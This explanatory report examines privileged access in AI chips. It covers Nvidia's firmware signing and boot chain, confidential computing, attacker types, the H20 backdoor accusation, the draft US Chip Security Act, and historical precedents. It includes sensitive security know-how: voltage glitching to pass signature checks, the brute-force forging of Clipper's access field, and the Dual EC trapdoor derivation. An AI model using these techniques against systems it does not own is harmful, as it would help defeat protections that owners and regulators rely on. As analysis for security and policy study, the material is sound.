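# Privileged access mechanisms in AI chips and their security

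## What privileged access in a chip is

A privileged access mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that lets a party other than the operator observe, change, restrict or stop the chip. Firmware is the low-level code that starts and manages a chip beneath the operating system. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are the processors that train and run AI models in data centres. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia.

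Some governments want AI chips to report their location, run only under licence, or include an off-switch that an authority can operate remotely. Critics say that someone else would eventually use the same access. The proposed US Chip Security Act and an allegation that Nvidia's H20 chip contained a backdoor have made this an active dispute. Even without such a law, parties other than the owner already have some control over current accelerators, starting when the chip powers on.

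### From power-on to a running chip

In a server with an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell GPU (Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is the next), startup begins with a root of trust, the small fixed part that holds secret keys and checks the first code to run. Some boards have two, and the first to start is a separate controller beside the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) identifies this controller as Microchip's CEC1736. An Nvidia engineer wrote in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, that it authenticates the firmware of the GPU's own security processor and controls the board's flash memory and any update to it.

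The GPU's own root of trust is the Foundation Security Processor, or FSP. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts running as soon as the GPU has power, from a boot ROM that nobody can rewrite. It runs independently of the server's main processor and finishes starting up before the operating system loads the GPU driver.

The driver then places firmware images in system memory and sends the FSP a message with their location, a hash (a short fingerprint of the code), a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts a first module, which verifies and loads the firmware of the GPU System Processor, an on-chip management processor. From then on, this processor initialises the hardware and allocates its resources, and work sent to the GPU depends on it.

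A chip must check that the public key delivered with its firmware is the right one, because a forger could sign their own firmware and include the matching public key. *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, describes the usual method. At manufacture or provisioning, someone burns a hash of the right public key into fuses in the chip. At each start, the boot ROM hashes the key that came with the firmware and uses that key to check the signature only if the two hashes match. The holder of the corresponding private key therefore decides what code the chip will run.

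On Hopper and Blackwell, that holder is Nvidia. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and that the hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. Nvidia says firmware authentication on its data-centre GPUs began with the earlier Volta generation, and that encrypted firmware and firmware revocation followed in Turing and Ampere. AMD's server processors also start from a fixed boot ROM in a dedicated security processor, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

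Owners can read and change Nvidia's kernel driver because its source code is published, but most of the security firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer what each processor does by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. The Linux kernel documentation describes the FSP as handling secure boot on Blackwell without SEC2, another security processor. However, Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2, as well as the FSP, can start the management processor from Blackwell onwards. This disagreement has little bearing on who holds authority, since both processors are inside the same trusted boundary and all the firmware needs an approved signature.

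Software can change some GPU settings without new firmware. Through the FSP, it can read and alter settings called knobs, which include error correction, the links between GPUs, and the confidential-computing mode. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value that takes effect at later starts. Part of the mechanism needed to restrict a feature therefore already exists.

The server board also has its own management processor, the baseboard management controller. It has separate memory and a separate network connection, so technicians can look after thousands of machines remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a login provides the equivalent of a keyboard and screen on the main processors, power control, updates to the board's firmware and, for the GPUs, inventory, temperature, performance counters and firmware updates. They add that the effects can be catastrophic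 if the wrong person gets this access. The credential is the operator's password. Someone who has it can install GPU firmware, but the GPU will still run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

### What confidential computing protects

In the ordinary mode, the server's administrator can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers, which is a problem for a customer who rents the machine. Confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced on its GPUs with Hopper, runs the customer's work in a hardware-protected area that even the administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The GPU reserves a protected region of memory, encrypts what crosses the connection to the main processor, and hides most of its registers behind a firewall. Before sending any data, the customer can check an attestation, which is a signed statement of the chip's identity and software.

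To measure how much the firewall hides, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register window of an H100 in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, first with the mode off and then with it on. Roughly 333,000 fields (7.94%) returned non-zero values with the mode off, compared with 1,042 (about 0.02%) with it on. The purpose of those 1,042 fields is not public, and Gu and colleagues called on Nvidia to explain them. They also found that the contents of the driver's commands to the on-chip management processor are encrypted but most of the metadata is readable, so a hostile host can follow the sequence of calls and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them.

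Confidential computing means that a customer no longer has to trust the operator. The customer must still trust Nvidia, because the identity key in each GPU's fuses, the firmware signatures and the service that reports revoked certificates all depend on the company. Confidential computing also does not guarantee that the chip will keep working. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial of service out of scope, because software cannot prevent an operator from cutting the power or the network. The most elaborate protection in current accelerators therefore guards against reading or altering a workload, but does very little to prevent someone from stopping it, which is the purpose of an off-switch.

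### The power to sign firmware

The key that signs a chip's firmware is already a broad form of privileged access. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that stops the chip from operating unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorises it. If they are right, a firmware update could add an off-switch to a chip that has none today. They also point out that outsiders could not do this alone, because the design is proprietary and the chip would reject code without the right signature. However, several firms make programmable parts for the same accelerator, so Nvidia's key is not the only one that matters.

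A dedicated off-switch differs from a firmware update in how it reaches the chip, what it can do and who may control it. Somebody has to install new firmware. In Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*, the operator runs a tool with the address, user name and password of the board's management processor, and sends one package to all the components in the GPU tray. If the operator never runs the tool, the old behaviour remains. An off-switch needs no later installation because its code is in place from the start, and it acts on a command or when a renewal doesn't arrive. New firmware can change anything that firmware controls, including how the chip handles data, whereas a well-made off-switch can only stop the chip. Nvidia signs the firmware, but a ministry could hold the key to the off-switch.

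However, an operator who declines a firmware update leaves known flaws open. The operator may also have to forgo the new driver, because firmware for the on-chip management processor normally comes bundled with it. Installing the update may be irreversible, since many devices have rollback protection, which stores a minimum version number in secure memory and blocks anything older. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that users of confidential computing on Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Rollback protection is useful because it stops an intruder from reinstalling an old version with a known hole, but it also prevents an operator from undoing unwelcome changes in an update.

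### If the owner can refuse

The Open Compute Project's specification would take much of this power away from makers. Under it, makers would keep no master unlock keys, backdoor keys or recovery keys, and would let the customer's keys replace their own. A device that checks two signatures, the maker's and the customer's, must enforce both, and neither may override the other.

One working design along these lines is Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips published by CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-hardware project under the Linux Foundation. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia have contributed to its specification. It provides for two signatures of equal force, so that the maker can vouch for the firmware and the owner can decide which updates go in. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes part of another open design, in which the owner signs the bootloader and the operating-system kernel.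 The chip's creator or current owner must first endorse a new owner's keys, so a thief can't simply install his own.

If firmware needs both the maker's and the owner's signatures, the maker cannot change it alone, and neither can anyone who has stolen the maker's key. An intruder on the board's management processor cannot install a version the owner never approved, even if the maker signed it. The owner still has no say over the boot ROM or the contents of the existing firmware, and cannot replace that firmware with their own version without the maker's signature.

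The owner's veto is a problem for a government that wants usage licences, because the owner can refuse the update that adds the licence requirement. Petrie and Aarne propose a way around this for a separate, sealed processor that would check rules on a chip's use. The processor would accept an update only if enough of a predefined group of parties had approved it, so even an owner who belonged to the group could be outvoted. A mandatory licence is hard to reconcile with the Open Compute Project's rule on keys, and engineering can't settle which should take priority.

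### Sorting the mechanisms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposals by what they do for a regulator: seven monitor, six verify and seven enforce. This grouping suits policy, but it puts cloud billing records and on-site inspections alongside circuits in the chip. Security risk depends more on what a mechanism lets someone do to the chip, who has the authority to use it, whether the chip's owner knows about it, and whether it needs a network connection.

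| Mechanism | What it allows | Who holds the authority | Does the owner know? | Does it need a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | Update, and through new code restrict or stop | Chip maker | Yes, though much of the code is closed | No, an operator can install from a local file |
| Management processor on the server board | Observe, update, cut power | Operator, or anyone with the operator's login | Yes | Yes, for remote use |
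| Attestation | Observe | Maker certifies the key; a verifier checks the report | Yes | Yes, if the verifier is elsewhere |
| Location check by timed replies | Observe | Whoever runs the timing servers | Yes, if the law or the seller discloses it | Yes |
| Stop command | Stop | Holder of the command key | Depends on disclosure | Yes |
| Expiring usage licence | Restrict or stop | Licence issuer | Depends on disclosure | Not necessarily |
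| Malicious change to the circuit (hardware trojan) | Depends on the design | Whoever inserted it | No | Depends on the trigger |

The management processor on the board is a borderline case. The operator normally uses it, and it counts as privileged access in the sense used here only when someone else gains access to it.

The last column is easy to misread, because disconnecting a chip from the internet can protect it from one kind of off-switch and trigger another. Disconnection blocks a stop command sent over the internet, but it also blocks online renewal of an expiring licence. Unless someone brings in a renewal by another route, the licence runs out and the chip slows down or stops.

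A backdoor is a privileged access mechanism that somebody has hidden from the chip's owner. A disclosed licence check is not a backdoor, and neither is the ordinary firmware-signing chain. Disclosure lets a buyer test the mechanism, monitor it, or buy something else. It does not stop a thief who obtains the keys, which is presumably why the Open Compute Project forbids makers to keep master keys, even disclosed ones. Closed firmware also makes it hard to tell whether a chip has a backdoor, because an owner can confirm that a disclosed function exists far more easily than that no undisclosed one does. Petrie and Aarne list deliberate security flaws that let insiders escape the controls as a separate hazard, and such flaws can pass for ordinary bugs.

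### Three attackers

Engineers tend to classify attackers by access and skill. The CHIPS Alliance specification distinguishes remote from physical access and laypeople from experts, and it excludes attackers who cut open the chip package. Ansari classifies attackers by resources, from commercial firms up to nation states. For access mechanisms, whom the attacker is working against matters at least as much, and three types of attacker cover most cases.

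A remote intruder comes in over a network, without a signing key or physical access, and needs a software flaw or a stolen password. The board's management processor is an obvious target. The victim is the owner, who may lose data or the use of the machines.

An operator with the hardware in hand can reflash memory, remove the card, attach probes or tamper with the power supply. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on signed firmware is to replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a device without protection against this, the check passes when it should fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* cites research that used precisely timed faults to get malicious firmware past the checks of AMD's security processor, and notes that the usual security model for confidential computing excludes physical attacks.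 The attacker may well be the chips' owner, such as a company that bought them lawfully and now wants to escape a location check. The attack then harms the government or treaty partner that relied on the check, or a customer renting the machine.

An insider or a state that obtains the signing keys, by theft, bribery or legal order, can sign its own code and the chip will accept it as valid, without any flaw to exploit. The damage can extend to every chip that installs the update, which is why proposals often involve splitting signing authority among several parties.

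A remote intruder threatens the chip's owner, whereas an operator with physical access to the hardware may be the owner. A single security rating for a mechanism would obscure this difference. A flaw that only someone with a soldering iron can exploit poses little risk to an owner with a locked data centre, but it could make an export rule unenforceable.

Each of these attackers can already make use of privileged parts in existing chips, so the risk of an added mechanism is what it would let them do that they couldn't do before. Suppose Nvidia added a licence check to its existing firmware and issued the licences with its existing keys. Someone who had stolen those keys would gain little, because they could already sign firmware that stops the chip, although they might no longer need an operator to install anything. A remote intruder could exploit any bugs in the code that reads licences.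 Even without an attacker, a long outage at the licence issuer could halt owners' working machines. If a ministry held a separate licensing key, thieves could target the ministry as well as Nvidia. If the mechanism could only report a location, someone who stole its key could expose or falsify locations but could not stop chips with that key alone.

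## What governments and Nvidia have said, and what the draft US law would require

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20 chip and to hand over supporting documents. The H20 is a less powerful version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. The US government had stopped its sale in April and agreed only in July to let it resume.

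### The H20 accusation

The regulator gave two grounds in its statement: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had described location tracking and remote shutdown for Nvidia's chips as mature technology. Neither ground is based on examining an H20. A bill in Congress shows what some lawmakers want, and an expert's opinion that engineers could build a function doesn't show that anyone has built it.

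The experts' claim closely resembles one that had already appeared in the American press. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. If the Chinese regulator drew on this reporting, it used an American argument for adding a control as evidence that the control already existed.

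The regulator released no firmware analysis, captured network traffic or circuit images with its statement, and appears to have released none since. A convincing finding would identify a firmware version and an undocumented command, and would let another laboratory repeat the test. Chinese companies own many H20s, so the lack of such a finding is weak evidence against the claim. It isn't stronger evidence because a state that discovered a working backdoor might keep it secret, and because closed firmware makes hidden functions hard to find. The summons is good evidence that officials in Beijing are suspicious, but it does little to show whether the chip has a backdoor.

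Sales of the H20 then collapsed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the US licence requirement took effect. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In November, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 sales for the latest quarter were about $50 million and that large orders had never materialised. She blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

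That collapse doesn't prove that Beijing believed its own accusation. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips anyway, and the American rules had changed twice in four months. The H200, a more powerful chip that the Trump administration opened to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, has also sold badly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

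### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia denied the accusation at once. On 5 August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips contain none of these and never should.

Reber argued that a control built into the hardware, beyond the owner's reach, is a single point of failure. Criminals and hostile states would look for it, and the owner couldn't remove it. He cited as a precedent Clipper, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. He rejected a popular comparison with features for remotely locating or wiping a phone, because the phone's user chooses to turn them on and controls them. He did not object to monitoring and diagnostic software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent.

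The denial has some value as evidence because Nvidia would face lawsuits and lose customers everywhere if a buyer caught it lying, and many of its buyers have the skill to check. But a company's word can't establish that a function is absent, and Nvidia did not open its security firmware to outside inspection to support the denial.

Reber denied only that Nvidia's chips contain a kill switch, which leaves open whether Nvidia could add one. If Petrie and Aarne are right, it could do so on existing GPUs through a firmware update, and Reber's statement would still be wholly true.

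His argument about risk is strongest against a hidden or hard-wired control, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. It is weaker against software that reports a chip's location but can't stop the chip. The bill then before Congress would initially have required no more than that kind of software.

### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight members from both parties introduced a House version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bills' stated aim was to catch diversion, the movement of exported chips to unauthorised places or users, and above all smuggling into China. A House committee approved a rewritten text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking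 page *Chip Security Act*.

Sponsors then tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, offered it in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*), but Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. In November, lawmakers circulated revised wording. By then, interest in the measure had grown because of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer suspected of passing restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows export law.

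On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico as saying this was his first signal of support. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that he was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. When she wrote, Congress had not published or passed the whole package, but her unnamed sources said that negotiators might release it within days and that the chip bills had changed little. The June amendment is therefore a good guide to the law that may result, though even small changes in wording could matter a great deal in the clauses discussed below.

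| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies location | A mechanism that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion |
| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reports to Commerce about suspected diversion or tampering | Mandatory for export licence holders | The Secretary of Commerce may require them |
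| Later, stronger mechanisms | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary may require those judged appropriate |
| Study of ways to verify workloads | Required | Not listed |
| Study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Required | Not listed |
| Off-switches | No mention | Nothing directs the Secretary to require one |
| Waiver | None | Available on stated conditions |

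Nearly every change gives the Secretary more discretion or requires less of exporters. The deleted studies matter most for security. They would have covered "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, in the U.S. Senate bill's phrase, which could have included slowing the chips down or switching them off. They would also have covered workload verification, which means checking what a chip computes as well as where it is. The June text no longer explicitly requests research on either.

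### What would satisfy the requirement

The June amendment defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. It then lists four kinds that count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
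- location checks in which a chip exchanges timed messages with a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements a company makes about its stock of chips, and are unrelated to the signed reports that a chip produces about itself. The company must certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

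The timed location check is the only option that necessarily involves a chip function serving someone other than the chip's operator. Inspectors can count servers and companies can sign declarations without one. Whether the law would add privileged access to AI chips therefore depends on which option the Secretary picks, and the Secretary may choose different options for different regions and companies. For example, a trusted American cloud company might only have to certify its inventory, while an unfamiliar buyer elsewhere might have to run location software.

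The June text does not require chips to be tagged, although Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs the measure, summed it up as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The text also bars reading the section as an order to impose location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so a mandatory check would most likely use software or firmware.

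This flexibility could make inspections easier to evade. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a site could move suspicious equipment before the auditors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The amendment requires a mechanism that permits "reliable verification", which gives the Secretary grounds to insist on surprise visits but doesn't oblige the Secretary to do so.

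The rule would cover AI chips and computers in a few US export-control categories, along with close equivalents, if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. It would not cover general-purpose processors, network switches or chips inside the United States. Under the amendment, the requirement would apply when a chip or computer is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On the natural reading, a chip already in a foreign data centre would not be covered until someone moved or sold it.

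The enforcement powers go beyond the requirement. The Secretary could verify the ownership and location of chips already abroad, and could keep a register of where each one is and who uses it. The register would help investigators spot missing chips. It would also be worth stealing, because an intruder could use it to locate advanced computing outside the United States without attacking a chip.

### The order of the deadlines

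An assessment of possible mechanisms and their costs would begin on the day of enactment. The Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and the end of December 2027. On that schedule, an assessment of possible enhancements would be due by the end of 2028 and then annually for three more years. Enhanced mechanisms resulting from the first of these annual assessments could become compulsory as late as the end of 2030.

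Rehman considers this far too slow given the pace of AI, but notes that Commerce could act before the deadlines. For security, the order of the steps is more worrying than their length. The amendment includes an analysis of new vulnerabilities only in the assessment due after two years, a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. The 2025 bill had the same flaw with a shorter gap, since it required location checks after six months and the vulnerability analysis after twelve.

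The duty also covers only the methods under study for the enhancements. The Secretary must analyse whether each of these could introduce new vulnerabilities. They are ways to prevent tampering and any other methods that the Secretary considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use. A location check that Commerce had already imposed might not be among them, in which case this duty would not require anyone to analyse it.

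Other provisions partly fill the gap. Before the first report, the Secretary must consult experts in firmware, hardware security and cybersecurity, and must use their comments to align the mechanisms with good security practice. For the enhanced mechanisms, the Secretary must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Under these provisions, the department could commission a full security review before the first rule, but it could probably also meet its deadline lawfully by holding the consultation and going ahead despite warnings.

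The waiver offers little help if a required mechanism turns out to be dangerous. To use it, the Secretary must find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have failed to deal with competing foreign chips the rule doesn't cover. Congress must also receive 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions suit a trade problem better than a security flaw. If a serious flaw were found, it would be quicker to change the rule to accept another mechanism, such as audits, until a fix was ready.

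### The clause on kill switches

The bill's wording supports neither of two common claims about kill switches as stated. Supporters often answer fears of remote shutdown by saying that the text forbids kill switches, and critics often reply that the bill would lead to them.

Under the clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. This item, the first in a list, also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, a phrase the text does not define.

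To "direct" an official is to impose a duty, so the clause means that this section does not oblige the Secretary to require an off-switch. It does not ban the Secretary from requiring one, which would take wording such as "the Secretary may not require". The clause also would not stop Nvidia from choosing to add an off-switch.

Even if the section does not require usage licences, it might allow the Secretary to require them. After the two-year assessment, the Secretary may require enhanced mechanisms, and the assessment can cover any method suitable for preventing unauthorised use. A usage licence would certainly prevent some unauthorised use, so a future Secretary could argue that the section permits one, and that the clause does not rule it out because it applies only to what the section directs.

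That argument would face serious objections. The enhancements are supposed to improve the mechanisms in the first rule, which are meant to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and switching a chip off doesn't help verify that. Nvidia's lawyers would add that Congress specifically excluded kill switches and dropped the study of altering chips' functions, so it can hardly have meant to authorise them through a general phrase. Their reading seems better. A mandatory off-switch issued under this section alone would have a weak legal basis, though the text doesn't rule it out.

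Another item in the same list preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. If the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already allows Commerce to attach conditions of this kind to export licences, the new section would not take that power away. To forbid off-switches, the bill would need a prohibition that named both the new section and the 2018 Act.

The critics' claim is partly about engineering and partly a forecast about politics. A location check would make chips respond regularly to an outside server, and a licence system could reuse some of that machinery. But making chips stop working, rather than just report their location, would need new firmware, which Nvidia can already sign without this law. The bill would add little to what Nvidia could technically do, but it would make it more normal for chips to report to someone other than their operator.

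### Whether chip makers can comply

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that the company could do what the bill would require. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays his summary of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Infobae, which also relayed the interview, Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

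Foster's account is one man's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass. But he is technically literate and spoke on the record about people who could contradict him. His account is also consistent with a statement from Nvidia, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". That is a weaker claim than saying a finished system would resist a determined smuggler.

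Much of the apparent contradiction goes away once writing location software is distinguished from running it on every exported chip. Nvidia's engineers may well be able to write the software for an H100, and the Action Fund reports that working prototypes exist on that chip. Running it reliably across many countries' networks, against owners who want to cheat, is a much larger task. The trade associations asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide it. The Action Fund has a point, although a pilot with a few large customers could supply some of the evidence without a worldwide rule.

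The "potentially infeasible" objection also applies to only part of the bill. The Secretary must use techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, and companies already know how to conduct audits and count inventory. If timed location checks proved impractical, Commerce could use those methods instead. The objection is therefore a much weaker argument against the law than against making timed location checks compulsory.

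Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the objection. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers must use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is good evidence that location reporting works when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show whether the tool would still work if a customer tampered with it. The requirement also weakens the distinction Reber drew in 2025, when he defended monitoring that customers choose, because these providers will have to accept monitoring as a condition of doing business.

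Another industry argument is that there is little smuggling to prevent. In an October 2026 statement to MIT Technology Review, relayed by Infobae, Nvidia described known diversion as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Known cases are only a lower bound, since they exclude smuggling that went undetected. A reliable location check would help to show whether Nvidia is right.

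### Foster's plan for operating licences

In 2025, Foster described to Reuters a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. Of these measures, the Chip Security Act includes only tracking. As Infobae observes, if the Act passes, the authorities could learn where a diverted chip is but could not use the law to disable it.

He now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before it connected, which makes this an off-switch as this report uses the term. The outline doesn't specify who would issue the licences, how long they would last, or what would happen to working data centres if the issuer's servers failed, and most of the security risk lies in those details.

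Critics can fairly cite this plan as evidence for their forecast, since Foster, a cosponsor of the tracking bill, openly intends to go further. The plan is also evidence that the tracking bill doesn't itself establish operating licences, because he would hardly need another bill if it did. Foster's party will control both chambers from January 2027, which should help him get a hearing. But the committee's 42 to 0 vote in March was for a way to detect diversion, and many of the members who voted for it may balk at operating licences, which would provide a way to turn off a customer's machines.

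## Cases in which deliberate access was built into products

Nvidia's appeal to Clipper is part of a wider argument from history, since companies and governments have built outside access into commercial products before. A handful of these cases are documented well enough to identify who built the access, whom they built it for, and who ended up using it. Most of the products carried communications and the access was for reading them, so their lessons apply unevenly to a chip off-switch. Accidental flaws, such as those in servers' management processors, are a different kind of evidence.

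### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip built so that police could still wiretap its users. The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, designed the chip's secret cipher, and a company called Mykotronx made the chips. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T had planned to sell a telephone encryptor without such access, but the government persuaded it to use Clipper, partly by agreeing to buy a large number. No other company ever produced a full product with Clipper. The government announced the access, so Clipper was not a backdoor in the strict sense, although many of the details were classified.

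For each conversation, the two chips shared an 80-bit session key. The sender also transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. This held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted under a key unique to that chip, and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all compatible chips. Police who intercepted a call would use the family key to read the serial number and take it, with legal authorisation, to two federal agencies. Each agency held half of that chip's unique key in escrow, and police needed both halves to recover the session key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had loaded a LEAF that looked valid, which was meant to force users to send one.

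Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested that last step on prototype cards the NSA had given him. The receiving chip didn't know the sender's unique key, so it couldn't tell whether the encrypted session key in the LEAF was the right one. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, so a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could try strings on his own card until one worked. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so a search took about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards working in parallel (Blaze, 1994, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*). Police who opened the forged field would find random bits in place of the session key. Blaze built a working version for encrypted file storage. He also showed that two users who had both modified their software could skip the search and send no LEAF, because the receiver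 could generate one and feed it to its own chip.

Blaze's paper is about users evading the escrow, though some accounts wrongly treat it as proof that outsiders could use the government's access to eavesdrop. Blaze wrote that none of his methods let an attacker discover the contents of encrypted traffic, and that in a sense they made users safer by removing the LEAF as a point of attack. Clipper is therefore a good precedent for access mechanisms that their targets can evade, but a weak one for Nvidia's warning about intruders. The fear that thieves would go after the escrowed keys was reasonable, but Blaze's experiments didn't test it.

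An AT&T spokesman objected, in an article archived by the digital-rights group EFF, that Blaze had attacked a card for stored files and email, and that users of a Clipper telephone couldn't get at the LEAF. He had a point about telephones, since Blaze thought 42 minutes was too long to wait for a call to connect. NIST (1994), the US standards institute, replied that the technology had met its basic objective of secure communication open to lawful wiretaps. That claim is hard to reconcile with Blaze's results for files and email.

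The possible repairs had drawbacks. A longer checksum would have defeated guessing, but the 128-bit field had no room for one. A chip could instead have shut itself down after too many wrong LEAFs, but Blaze pointed out that an adversary who could inject noise into the line could then disable the chip.

The Clipper chip failed mainly for reasons other than the flaw in its Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). AT&T's encryptor cost over $1,000 at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and Blaze thinks the market would have rejected key escrow even if the LEAF had been sound. The government had given up on key escrow by the end of the decade.

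### Dual EC and Juniper's firewalls

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. Dual EC is a method for stretching a small random secret into a long stream of them. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace it to the NSA in *Dual EC*, although NIST published it as a standard in June 2006 under the names of two of its own staff. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was measurably biased. It also depended on two published constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output.

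The constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number n means adding it to itself n times. That is quick to do, but on a curve of this size nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and nP to n. Dual EC keeps a secret number s, called its state. At each step it uses the horizontal coordinate of a point, written x( ), twice:

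- the output is x(sQ), with 2 of its 32 bytes removed;
- the next state is x(sP).

Suppose an eavesdropper sees one output. Trying all 65,536 values of the two missing bytes produces a short list of candidates for the point sQ. For most people this is no help, because the next state comes from sP. But suppose the person who chose the constants knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

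Multiplying the observed point by d gives sP, which gives the next state and lets the eavesdropper calculate all later output, including secret keys. The coordinate leaves the point's sign open, but both signs lead to the same next state. Whoever picks the constants can easily get d by choosing a secret number first and using it to compute one point from the other, but everyone else would have to work out d from the two points.

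Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce private emails from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". An eavesdropper would need that private key. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" a different way of generating Q, which would have made the private key much harder to know, and had barred him from discussing it publicly.

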